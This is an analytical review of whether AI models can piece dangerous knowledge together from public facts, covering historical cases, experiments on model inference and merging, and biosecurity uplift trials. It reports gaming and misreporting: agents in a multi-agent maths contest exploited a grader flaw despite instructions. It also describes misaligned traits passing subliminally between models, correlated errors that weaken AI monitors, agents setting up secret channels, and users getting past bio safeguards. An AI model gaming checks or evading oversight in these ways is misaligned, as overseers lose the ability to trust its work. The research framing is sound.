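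Identifying which connections matter is harder than finding them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an attempt to automatically rank everything that might be linked to Raynaud's disease. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared intermediate topics and 1,512th when it used a more refined statistical measure, so a doctor working down either list would have tested more than a thousand other candidates first. The program used only statistics on which terms appear together, so a current language model might do far better. Still, Swanson and Smalheiser thought that recognising a meaningful connection took a high level of subject expertise, and they designed their software to help an expert rather than replace one.

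### Secrets made of public facts

The American government can classify a collection of information even when each item in it is unclassified. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows this if the collection reveals an association or relationship that meets the order's normal standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. Suppose an army base orders 400 Arctic sleeping bags, cancels all leave in March and hires two Norwegian teachers. No single record is very sensitive, but anyone who sees all three can guess where the soldiers are going and when.

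The rule shows that officials take the effect seriously, but not how often it causes harm. Its last condition is a useful test for claims about AI, because a collection of facts does not meet it through size alone. Swanson's conclusion about fish oil would pass, since no single article contained it. A model that only repeats one dangerous page would fail, however many other pages it was trained on. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it gives officials no power over a citizen who compiles notes from library books.

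In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article on the principle behind the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had written the article and said he had worked out the principle from published material, tours of weapons plants and conversations. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private person produces it. The government also argued that public information could become a grave danger "when drawn together, synthesized and collated".

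Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a bomb would require enormous resources, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing similar information. The government then dropped the case before any higher court had ruled on the question, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

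So a determined outsider could reconstruct the outline of something the government had guarded for almost three decades. But Morland didn't rely on library research alone. He also toured plants and questioned people. Officials had also declassified some weapons reports by mistake, and a researcher for the defence found them on a library's open shelves during the case.

It is unclear whether Morland's article was dangerous. The judge feared that it would save a country time in developing a hydrogen bomb, but no country is publicly known to have obtained one with the article's help. The lawsuit made an obscure article famous and gave readers reason to think Morland was broadly right, so it may have spread the idea more than the magazine could have. Bostrom describes this kind of backfire.

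### The Nth Country Experiment

The closest historical test of the argument took place at the American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. By the end of 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the laboratory wanted to know how easily an "Nth" country could follow them. It hired young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive that would matter militarily to a small country. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work in 1964. Pipkorn later left, and Robert Selden joined.

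The physicists could use computers and read anything in the open literature, but nothing secret. By later accounts, when they wanted to run a test that a real team would need, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff with access to secret data sent back the likely result.

The project ended in 1967. The physicists had needed about two and a half years and about three person-years of work. The government has released the laboratory's summary report only in heavily censored form, but the released text indicates that weapons experts considered the design credible.

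This strongly supports the claim that scattered public facts can add up to a closely guarded secret. It also suggests that joining the facts was never the main barrier, since any country that could afford the rest of a nuclear programme could afford three person-years of physicists. The participants did not have to obtain nuclear material, build the device or test it. If a whole programme took 5,000 person-years, a model that did all the design work instantly would save 0.06% of the labour. The saving could be much larger for fraud or cyberattacks, which require little more than knowledge and a computer.

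The Livermore experiment used trained physicists, so its result is weak evidence of what novices could do. It had only one team and no comparison group. The participants already knew from Hiroshima that the problem had a solution, which is the kind of knowledge Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

The laboratory staff gave the physicists expert feedback in place of tests that a real country would have had to run for itself, so the physicists weren't relying purely on public information. This makes the experiment a less clean test of what public sources contain, but a better analogy for someone working with an AI model. The analogy holds only as far as the model's predictions are as good as those of people with secret data.

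### Knowledge that texts leave out

An old objection to this argument is that dangerous work depends on tacit knowledge. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for it in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Drawing on interviews with weapons designers, they argued that design relies on judgment that newcomers acquire by working for years beside experienced colleagues. If a generation stopped designing weapons, the skill could die out even though the documents survived, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

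They also looked at countries that built the bomb after the United States. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies and still took four years after the war to test a bomb. British scientists had worked on the American project, yet Britain took more than five years to get from its 1947 decision to its first test. If documents were enough, both countries would probably have been quicker. The delays are ambiguous evidence, though, because both also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material.

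In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser whose design had already been published. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. The successful ones had all been in contact with people who had a working laser.

The standard example for terrorism is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, private premises and several members with scientific degrees, yet its repeated attempts to spread disease are not known to have killed anyone. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was an important reason for the failure. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), also stresses organisation,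 because secrecy and poor management prevent a group's members from learning from one another.

Aum's chemical programme produced an agent that killed people, though far fewer than the cult had hoped, so Aum is only limited evidence for the common claim that terrorists cannot turn documents into weapons. The cult's biological programme failed for several reasons. A knowledgeable adviser might have spotted some of the technical mistakes, but could hardly have made its leaders run a competent laboratory.

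The natural reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that a language model, unlike a text, can help a user who goes wrong by prompting for details, analyzing a photograph and suggesting a change. Such help was part of what the researchers Collins studied got from colleagues who had already built the laser. The reply is strongest for knowledge that textbook writers left out only because they thought it too obvious or trivial. Much of that knowledge, such as common beginner mistakes, is in forum threads that developers use to train models.

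Coaching helps less with manual and perceptual skills. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a novice who can't feel the difference can't report it to the model, which can correct only what he describes or shows. He will still have to learn partly from failed loaves. And if experts have never written down the necessary judgment, a model can't learn it directly from their writing. We can't tell from history how much a patient coach would help, so researchers run trials to measure uplift.

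### Retrieving old hazards and deriving new ones

The argument tends to treat "assembling knowledge" as one ability when it covers two. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) treats language models as an information hazard in Bostrom's sense and distinguishes repeating dangerous information that is already online from deriving original insights for harmful ends. For the first, he cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 could supply accurate, public but hard-to-find information in risky fields. For the second, he had only preliminary evidence from 2023 that models could synthesise and infer in technical fields such as biochemistry. He concluded only that it was "not implausible" that future systems could help with more sophisticated threats, and the models he considered are now old.

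The difference is important because a retrieved method may come with a reliable published account of someone using it, which shows the reader that it can work. A derived method is a hypothesis, as fish oil was before the Albany trial, and Bekhuis points out that such hypotheses still need independent experiments. Weapons experiments require money and skill, may injure the people who run them, and can attract the police.

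Swanson's work is good evidence that new ideas can be derived from published facts, but he derived a possible remedy and left the testing to doctors. Morland and the Livermore physicists were rediscovering something their government already knew, so they could be sure there was an answer to find. Aum tried to make kinds of weapons that states had developed decades earlier. No one in these cases derived a new means of mass harm from public facts. The fear that a model will do so is a reasonable extrapolation from Swanson's work, because the reasoning that connects a diet to a disease can equally connect a cause to an injury. Experiments on whether models can infer facts absent from their training text are more direct evidence about this risk than these historical cases.

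The two abilities would also help different people. Retrieval is most useful to people who know little about a subject, since experts already know where to look. Derivation is most useful to people who can test what the model proposes, and they tend to have training, money and a laboratory.

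## Experiments on models: combining, sharing and repeating knowledge

Don Swanson had to read two medical literatures to connect fish oil with Raynaud's disease. A large model's training text probably contains both, so training alone might leave the model with a conclusion that appears in none of the documents. If so, developers who delete every mention of a dangerous fact from the text may still produce a model that can state it.

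### Inferring what no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this with harmless secrets. They gave five famous cities meaningless names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from another place. These places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added random errors to the distances so that the model could not simply match them with memorised figures.

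After training, the researchers asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it write out its reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had learned to pick the local food, giving the right dish a probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

In another task, the model saw only single coin tosses and had to learn how biased each coin was. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses for 90% confidence, so the model could not have learned the answer from just a few documents. The models' estimates were often poor, but in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could use them to tell which coin a model had trained on. In a third task, the model saw pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, and could often write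 down the rule connecting them, in this case dividing by three and rounding down.

The ability was inconsistent. GPT-3.5 struggled with more complicated rules and did poorly, though better than chance, when the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed rules. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues still thought the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning.

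The city task is also easier than it looks, because GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris was and only had to attach a new label to it. A person could identify the city from three distances using a globe and string, although the researchers did not test how few statements the model needed. By contrast, a developer who deletes a dangerous method from the training text removes the method itself as well as its name. The number rules are a closer parallel, because the model learned to state rules such as "add 883" that had probably not appeared often in its earlier training. Even so, real hints about a dangerous method would not come in thousands of uniform examples.

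*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) studied whether a model can use a description from its training to explain something in a later prompt. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no samples of these habits. They then gave GPT-4o a conversation in which its own earlier replies showed one of the habits, and asked the model its name.

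GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no earlier replies, and this rose to at least 84% after one or more German replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none, so the method worked in one of six combinations of model and chatbot. In a second experiment, GPT-4o learned Axolotl's habit faster if it had first trained on the descriptions. It reached the same level after four rounds of practice as an ordinary copy did after seven.

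Imran and colleagues also cite studies in which models struggled to chain together facts from separate documents, as Swanson did in his inference about fish oil. These experiments therefore give only weak support to the fear that a model will silently draw such conclusions during training. They also used models that are now old. A current model that searches the literature and writes out its reasoning can connect the facts one step at a time, which is easier for the model and leaves a record that a developer can check.

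### How much the weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's weights can hold. They trained hundreds of models on random strings of bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. The researchers gave each model more strings until the total it stored stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

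For a model with a trillion weights, this would give:

$$10^{12} \text{ weights} \times 3.6 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits} = 450 \text{ gigabytes}$$

That is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiment had about 1.5 billion weights. Facts may also take up more room than random bits. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight, which would be 250 gigabytes for a trillion weights. The models reached this capacity only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 repetitions, they stored roughly half as much.

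The weights of our imaginary model could hold 450 gigabytes of text, about 15 times the size of the English Wikipedia without its pictures. But Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion fragments of words. At four characters each, that is about 60,000 gigabytes, more than 130 times what the weights could hold. Text is repetitive, so it compresses well, but even at a tenth of its size the training text would not fit.

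A model therefore can't be a complete copy of the written record. It keeps general patterns and what many documents repeat, but loses much of what appears only once. This matters for misuse because an obscure detail in a single old paper is among the things a model is least likely to remember. But an agent with a search tool can still look up such a detail.

### Merging separately trained copies

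Hinton's argument depends on whether copies can average what they have learned without spoiling it. In one of the basic experiments, from 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. Averaging the two networks' weights produced a network that read digits better than either of them if both had started from the same random weights, but much worse than both if they had started from different ones.

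Two networks can do the same job with their nodes in a different order. If one network uses its first node to detect curves and its second to detect corners, and the other does the opposite, averaging them produces two nodes that respond weakly to both shapes and aren't much use. Researchers can sometimes fix this by rearranging one network's nodes to match the other's, but the method has worked best on fairly small image models.

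Merging models can reduce accuracy even when they share a starting point. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained separate copies of one image model on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, then added the copies' changes to the original weights. The merged model kept about 99% of the separate copies' accuracy with two tasks and about 91% with all eight. Prateek Yadav and colleagues (2023) traced much of the loss to two causes. Many small changes contribute little to a copy's own task but disturb the others, and training raises some weights for one task but lowers them for another. Their method, TIES-Merging, drops the small changes and, where the remaining changes conflict, keeps those in the stronger direction.

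In a later study, Yadav and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight specialised language models with as many as 64 billion weights, and found that larger models merge better. That is encouraging for Hinton's picture, although eight specialists are far fewer than thousands of copies in different jobs. Settling conflicts in favour of the stronger direction could also erase the rare lessons that would make so many copies worth having.

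Merging works much better when copies do it often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) developed a training method called DiLoCo for computers linked by slow connections. Eight copies of a model each train alone for 500 steps, then average their changes, apply the result with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the same weights. The final model was as good as one whose copies had exchanged updates at every step, and training it took 500 times less communication. The final model was about as good even when each copy trained on a different kind of text.

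Those models had at most 400 million weights, but researchers have since used the method on larger ones. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on computers on three continents. Zachary Charles and colleagues (2025) tested DiLoCo on models of up to ten billion weights and found that splitting the work among more copies lowers quality somewhat, but less so as models get larger. Another 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges only part of the weights at a time, so it needs much less bandwidth.

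Copies of a model can therefore train separately for hundreds of steps and still be averaged into one good model. However, these copies all have the same task, predicting text that the developer chose in advance, and each can correct in the next round any damage from the last averaging. Copies that did different jobs for a month at a time would lose most of these advantages.

### Traits that pass between related models

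Hidden habits can spread when one model trains on another's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted solely of numbers in the right format, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

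The researchers repeated the experiment with a model made malicious by earlier training on insecure computer code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output before training the second model on it. The second model still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on a normal model's numbers.

The trait passed mainly between models that shared a starting point. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano had no reliable effect on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cloud and colleagues also proved mathematically that if two models begin with the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs will move the second towards the first, whatever the outputs are about. Like averaging, this method works well between related models and badly between unrelated ones.

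This is the most worrying of these experiments for the question of common goals, because it shows that copies could pick up each other's motives as well as facts through data that looks harmless to a human reader. But the transfer requires training. The second model did not acquire the preference when the researchers only put the numbers in its prompt. Agents that exchange messages but whose weights stay fixed should therefore be safe from this effect, though they can still persuade each other openly.

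### A hundred agents with a shared library

Google DeepMind's experiment of September 2026 shows how agents with fixed weights influence each other. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems ranging from simple exercises to unproved conjectures. According to Clark, the agents could post on a public board, message each other privately, and read a library of every solution the automatic grader had accepted. They were instructed not to cheat and warned that the organisers would detect cheating and give no credit for it.

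In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that made it accept worthless proofs. The accepted proofs appeared in the library, where other agents could copy the method, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

Nine agents used the flaw despite their instructions, and five more hesitated before joining in. Twenty-four refused and protested. The other 62 never noticed the flaw because the problems ran out so quickly. One protester stopped proving theorems until someone restored the integrity of the contest, and another announced on the public board that the whole conference was a sham. Several agents, including some that had cheated, submitted technical proposals for fixing the flaw.

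The design of the contest explains some of the cheating. A problem left the pool once it counted as solved, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the credit to a trivial fake. Some agents also saw fake proofs get through and concluded that the warning was a bluff. The protesters had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library, and nobody was reading the complaints as they came in.

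The agents pooled their findings quickly, and doing so was effective for cheating. Although they had identical weights and instructions, they did not act as a single agent, apparently because they saw different things at different times.

The percentages are not a general estimate of how many agents are honest, because a different prize rule, or a flaw that was harder to use, might have changed all of them. At least one agent guessed that the exercise was a test of its conduct, which may have influenced what it did. According to The Indian Express, the researchers recommend that developers provide communication channels they can monitor, since agents without any would set up secret ones. That is plausible, and the agents' use of the open board to expose cheating supports it. But these agents all had official channels, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done without them.

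### Whether different models think alike

The weights of models from different companies can't be averaged, and hidden traits don't pass easily between these models. But they might still produce the same ideas, as *Artificial Hivemind*, published in October 2025, claims. Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and chose 100 for their main test. They had each model answer every request 50 times. A program then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The similarity score is close to 1 for two answers with almost the same wording and meaning, and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

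When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models gave exactly the same motto about success and wealth, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so this is little evidence of similarity between rival companies' models. A better example is that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

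Pairs of answers to randomly chosen requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is very easy to exceed, because an answer about a new religion and an answer about oxygen in the air will differ however unoriginal the models are. They wanted to know how similar two answers to the same request are when their ideas differ, for instance when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief.

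They used two methods to find pairs of answers with different ideas among the original study's own answers. The first used a statistical procedure to group the answers by similarity, and the second used a language model to read each answer and label its main idea. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, but 32% of them with the first method and 20% with the second scored above the original study's threshold of 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore does not establish that two answers express the same idea.

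This removes only part of the effect. In one of the original tests, which used a setting meant to make the answers more varied, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request still scored above 0.8. That is two to three times the share for different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured an average similarity of 0.805 within their 15 newer models, so the concentration persists in newer releases.

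The comparison with different ideas may understate how similar models' answers are, because both answers in each pair come from models. If all models share a style, that style raises the baseline. Human answers would settle this, but they are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect them for three requests, but abandoned the results because they suspected that most participants had used a chatbot.

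They also found that rewording a request makes the answers measurably more varied. Telling the model that it is a poet known for startling images worked best. But this and the other strong rewordings did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas, and the labelling model could not classify about 40% of the answers, up from 20%. The answers written in the poet role may contain new ideas, or they may express the old ones more obscurely.

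On balance, models do seem to repeat themselves and one another more than the request alone requires, though nobody yet knows how much more.

### Shared mistakes

Similarity between models is easier to measure when questions have right answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time.

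Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a well-written wrong option tempts people too. But agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design, and the more accurate models made especially similar mistakes even when their makers and designs differed. This last finding weakens the hope that better models will catch each other's errors. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same trend, and also that models used as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them.

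Developers increasingly rely on one model to check another's work, but how much this helps depends on whether the models' mistakes are independent. Suppose a model misses 10% of dangerous requests, and a second model with the same failure rate checks everything the first lets through. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both. If the second model misses half of the requests that the first missed, 5% get past both. A second copy of the same model with the same instructions might catch almost none of the requests that the first missed.

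Shared mistakes also affect people who never see the models. If one employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant, she can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses models that make the same mistake, she may be rejected everywhere. Similarly, an attacker who finds a phrase that gets past one copy's safeguards can use it on every other copy.

Copies of a model can share bad conduct as well as factual errors. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that whatever leads one copy to misbehave in a situation may lead many others to do the same. In the DeepMind experiment, 14 copies cheated and 24 protested, so the correlation was far from perfect. But the protesters had noticed the cheating as it happened, and a developer who uses copies to police one another would be relying on enough of them noticing in time.

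## Trials with people and expert forecasts of misuse

Experiments on a model can show what it knows or can infer, but most kinds of misuse also need a person who can use the answers. To measure how much a model helps, researchers give it to some volunteers, withhold it from others and compare the two groups' results. No trial can show how likely a real attack is, so researchers ask experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the probability.

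### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials use a design from medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group may use the internet and one or more models, while the control group may use only the internet. The assignment must be random because volunteers who would choose to use a model may also be keener or more able. The difference between the groups' results directly measures marginal risk, at least compared with using an ordinary search engine.

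Researchers should register the main outcome before they see any results. If a trial measures 20 unrelated things, it has a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level even when the model has no effect, and researchers may be tempted to report that one. Graders should also not know which group the work came from.

These precautions don't help with small numbers. Suppose 5% of people can do a task whether or not they have a model, and each group has 100 people. Chance could easily produce three successes in one group and seven in the other, making it look as if the model had more than doubled the success rate. Researchers therefore report an interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. When successes are rare, the width of the interval depends mostly on how many people succeed, so a trial with 150 participants and nine successes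 is much less informative than its size suggests.

### Plans on paper

In the first trials, participants produced written answers and plans. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. RAND, an American research organisation, published a similar study the same month, in which 15 small teams planned a biological attack with or without a model. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both studies are now out of date. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the RAND teams had models from the summer of 2023.

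Gupta and colleagues describe a much larger trial that Amazon ran on one of its models before release. The trial had 527 participants with little relevant training and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start. Others wrote one using only the internet, and some of them came back the next day to improve their plans with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

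Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard; the biological plans, written by 139 of the participants, did not. Amazon then changed the model's training and its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that results from a repeat test no longer exceeded the threshold.

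This is a demanding standard, so "no material uplift" does not rule out smaller gains. Graders also rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans written with its help, so good instructions did not reliably lead to better plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are specialists' opinions about what would have happened.

Anthropic has also run such trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) mention that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. A company that has to decide within weeks whether to release a model may reasonably act on a trial that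 small, but the trial can't measure the effect precisely.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the only large trial so far in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 the internet only.

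Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

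The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Dividing one rate by the other gives the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models doing anything from cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to multiplying them by about two and a half. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

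Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks proved far harder, so the trial had too few successes to reliably detect a moderate effect. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size would require more than 300 people in each group.

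After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit is 85.5%. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less weight than a registered outcome because the researchers chose it after the main result had disappointed them.

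Other results were consistent with this. On one core task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but not to have helped many finish.

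The trial makes a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase in success, unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025. It does not prove that models are safe or that they are dangerous, because the interval for a typical task includes both no effect and a doubling of success. A doubling could matter a great deal if the people using the models were dangerous.

The trial's conditions were also easier than real life in some ways and harder in others, and nobody knows whether these differences cancel out. A real attacker would have to find the premises, equipment and materials that the participants were given, and would have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But he could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask a knowledgeable friend, all of which the trial's rules forbade. He might also not be a novice.

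Five people in the control group, all with almost no laboratory experience, completed all three core tasks with only the internet for guidance. Their lack of tacit knowledge was therefore a serious obstacle but did not make the work impossible, at least in a well-stocked laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that novices can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks and that only expert judgment takes years.

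### Knowledge tests and trials at a computer

The models helped much less than their scores on written tests would have led one to expect. The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, another non-profit in Cambridge, published in 2025. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, which textbooks often leave out. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test. The latest models scored from 55% to 61% by May 2026, about as well as teams of the top virologists.

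The experts' score looks worse than it is because each question lists between four and ten statements, and a person scores only by identifying every correct one. On a question with five statements, someone guessing true or false for each would be right about 3% of the time, and an expert who got four of the five would score nothing. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and could not consult colleagues. Still, the models were marked the same way, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

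Zhang and colleagues tested how well novices do with a model's help, which the model's own score doesn't measure. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer computer-based tasks under one condition or the other. The study used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

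With models, the novices were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is probably a ratio of odds, because the largest gain on any single set of questions was only about fourfold. If so, an accuracy of 20% would rise to about 51%, or two and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and the whole interval is well above 1, the value for no effect. The novices with models even beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% and the experts 22%, as the Hindustan Times reports.

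In many cases, though, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't yet know how to get the best out of the models. They also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

The study has weaknesses. Most of the results on written questions come from ten people, some participants had worked with language models before, and a few found questions from two of the tests online. Participants who had a model knew they had one, and may have tried harder or trusted the answers more. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain an effect this large. But a model can do the tasks almost entirely by itself, so they are a poor guide to work that someone has to do by hand.

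### Why good answers did not carry over to the laboratory

Both trials used models from about the same time, so better models cannot explain why one found a large effect and the other did not. Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, using precise technical language and including the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may not recognise a bad answer. Participants in the laboratory trial seem to have discovered this. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

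About 40% of the participants who had the models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used the models more did not do better. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show manual skills that are hard to put into words.

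Mistakes also matter more in laboratory work than on a test. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 90% on a test. In a project where a mistake in any of 20 decisions ruins the result, the same accuracy gives a 12% chance of making no mistakes. The participants could try again as often as they liked, so their odds were better than this, but only if they noticed that something had gone wrong and could tell which decision had caused it.

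The participants had little practical laboratory experience, but the models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to try to find out how much these errors mattered. They concentrated on one core task, which began with choosing the right materials from a supplied stock, a step that requires analysis on a computer but no manual skill.

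The notebooks suggest that laboratory skill was less of an obstacle than the original count made it seem. In that count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. Many people had in fact requested several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and the 12 successes are 41% of those 29.

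If all 60 had begun with the right choices and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. It also leaves out the control group, so it doesn't show how the two groups would have compared if the models had given perfect advice. Still, it shows that the trial is weaker evidence for a barrier of tacit knowledge than it first appeared. Part of what held people back was bad advice, which developers can fix by making better models.

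### No laboratory result yet for newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models to confirm it. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still relies on the mid-2025 trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory.

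The delay has practical causes, which one of the trial's senior researchers describes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, it cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Developers usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using them to check whether the quicker written tests are reliable.

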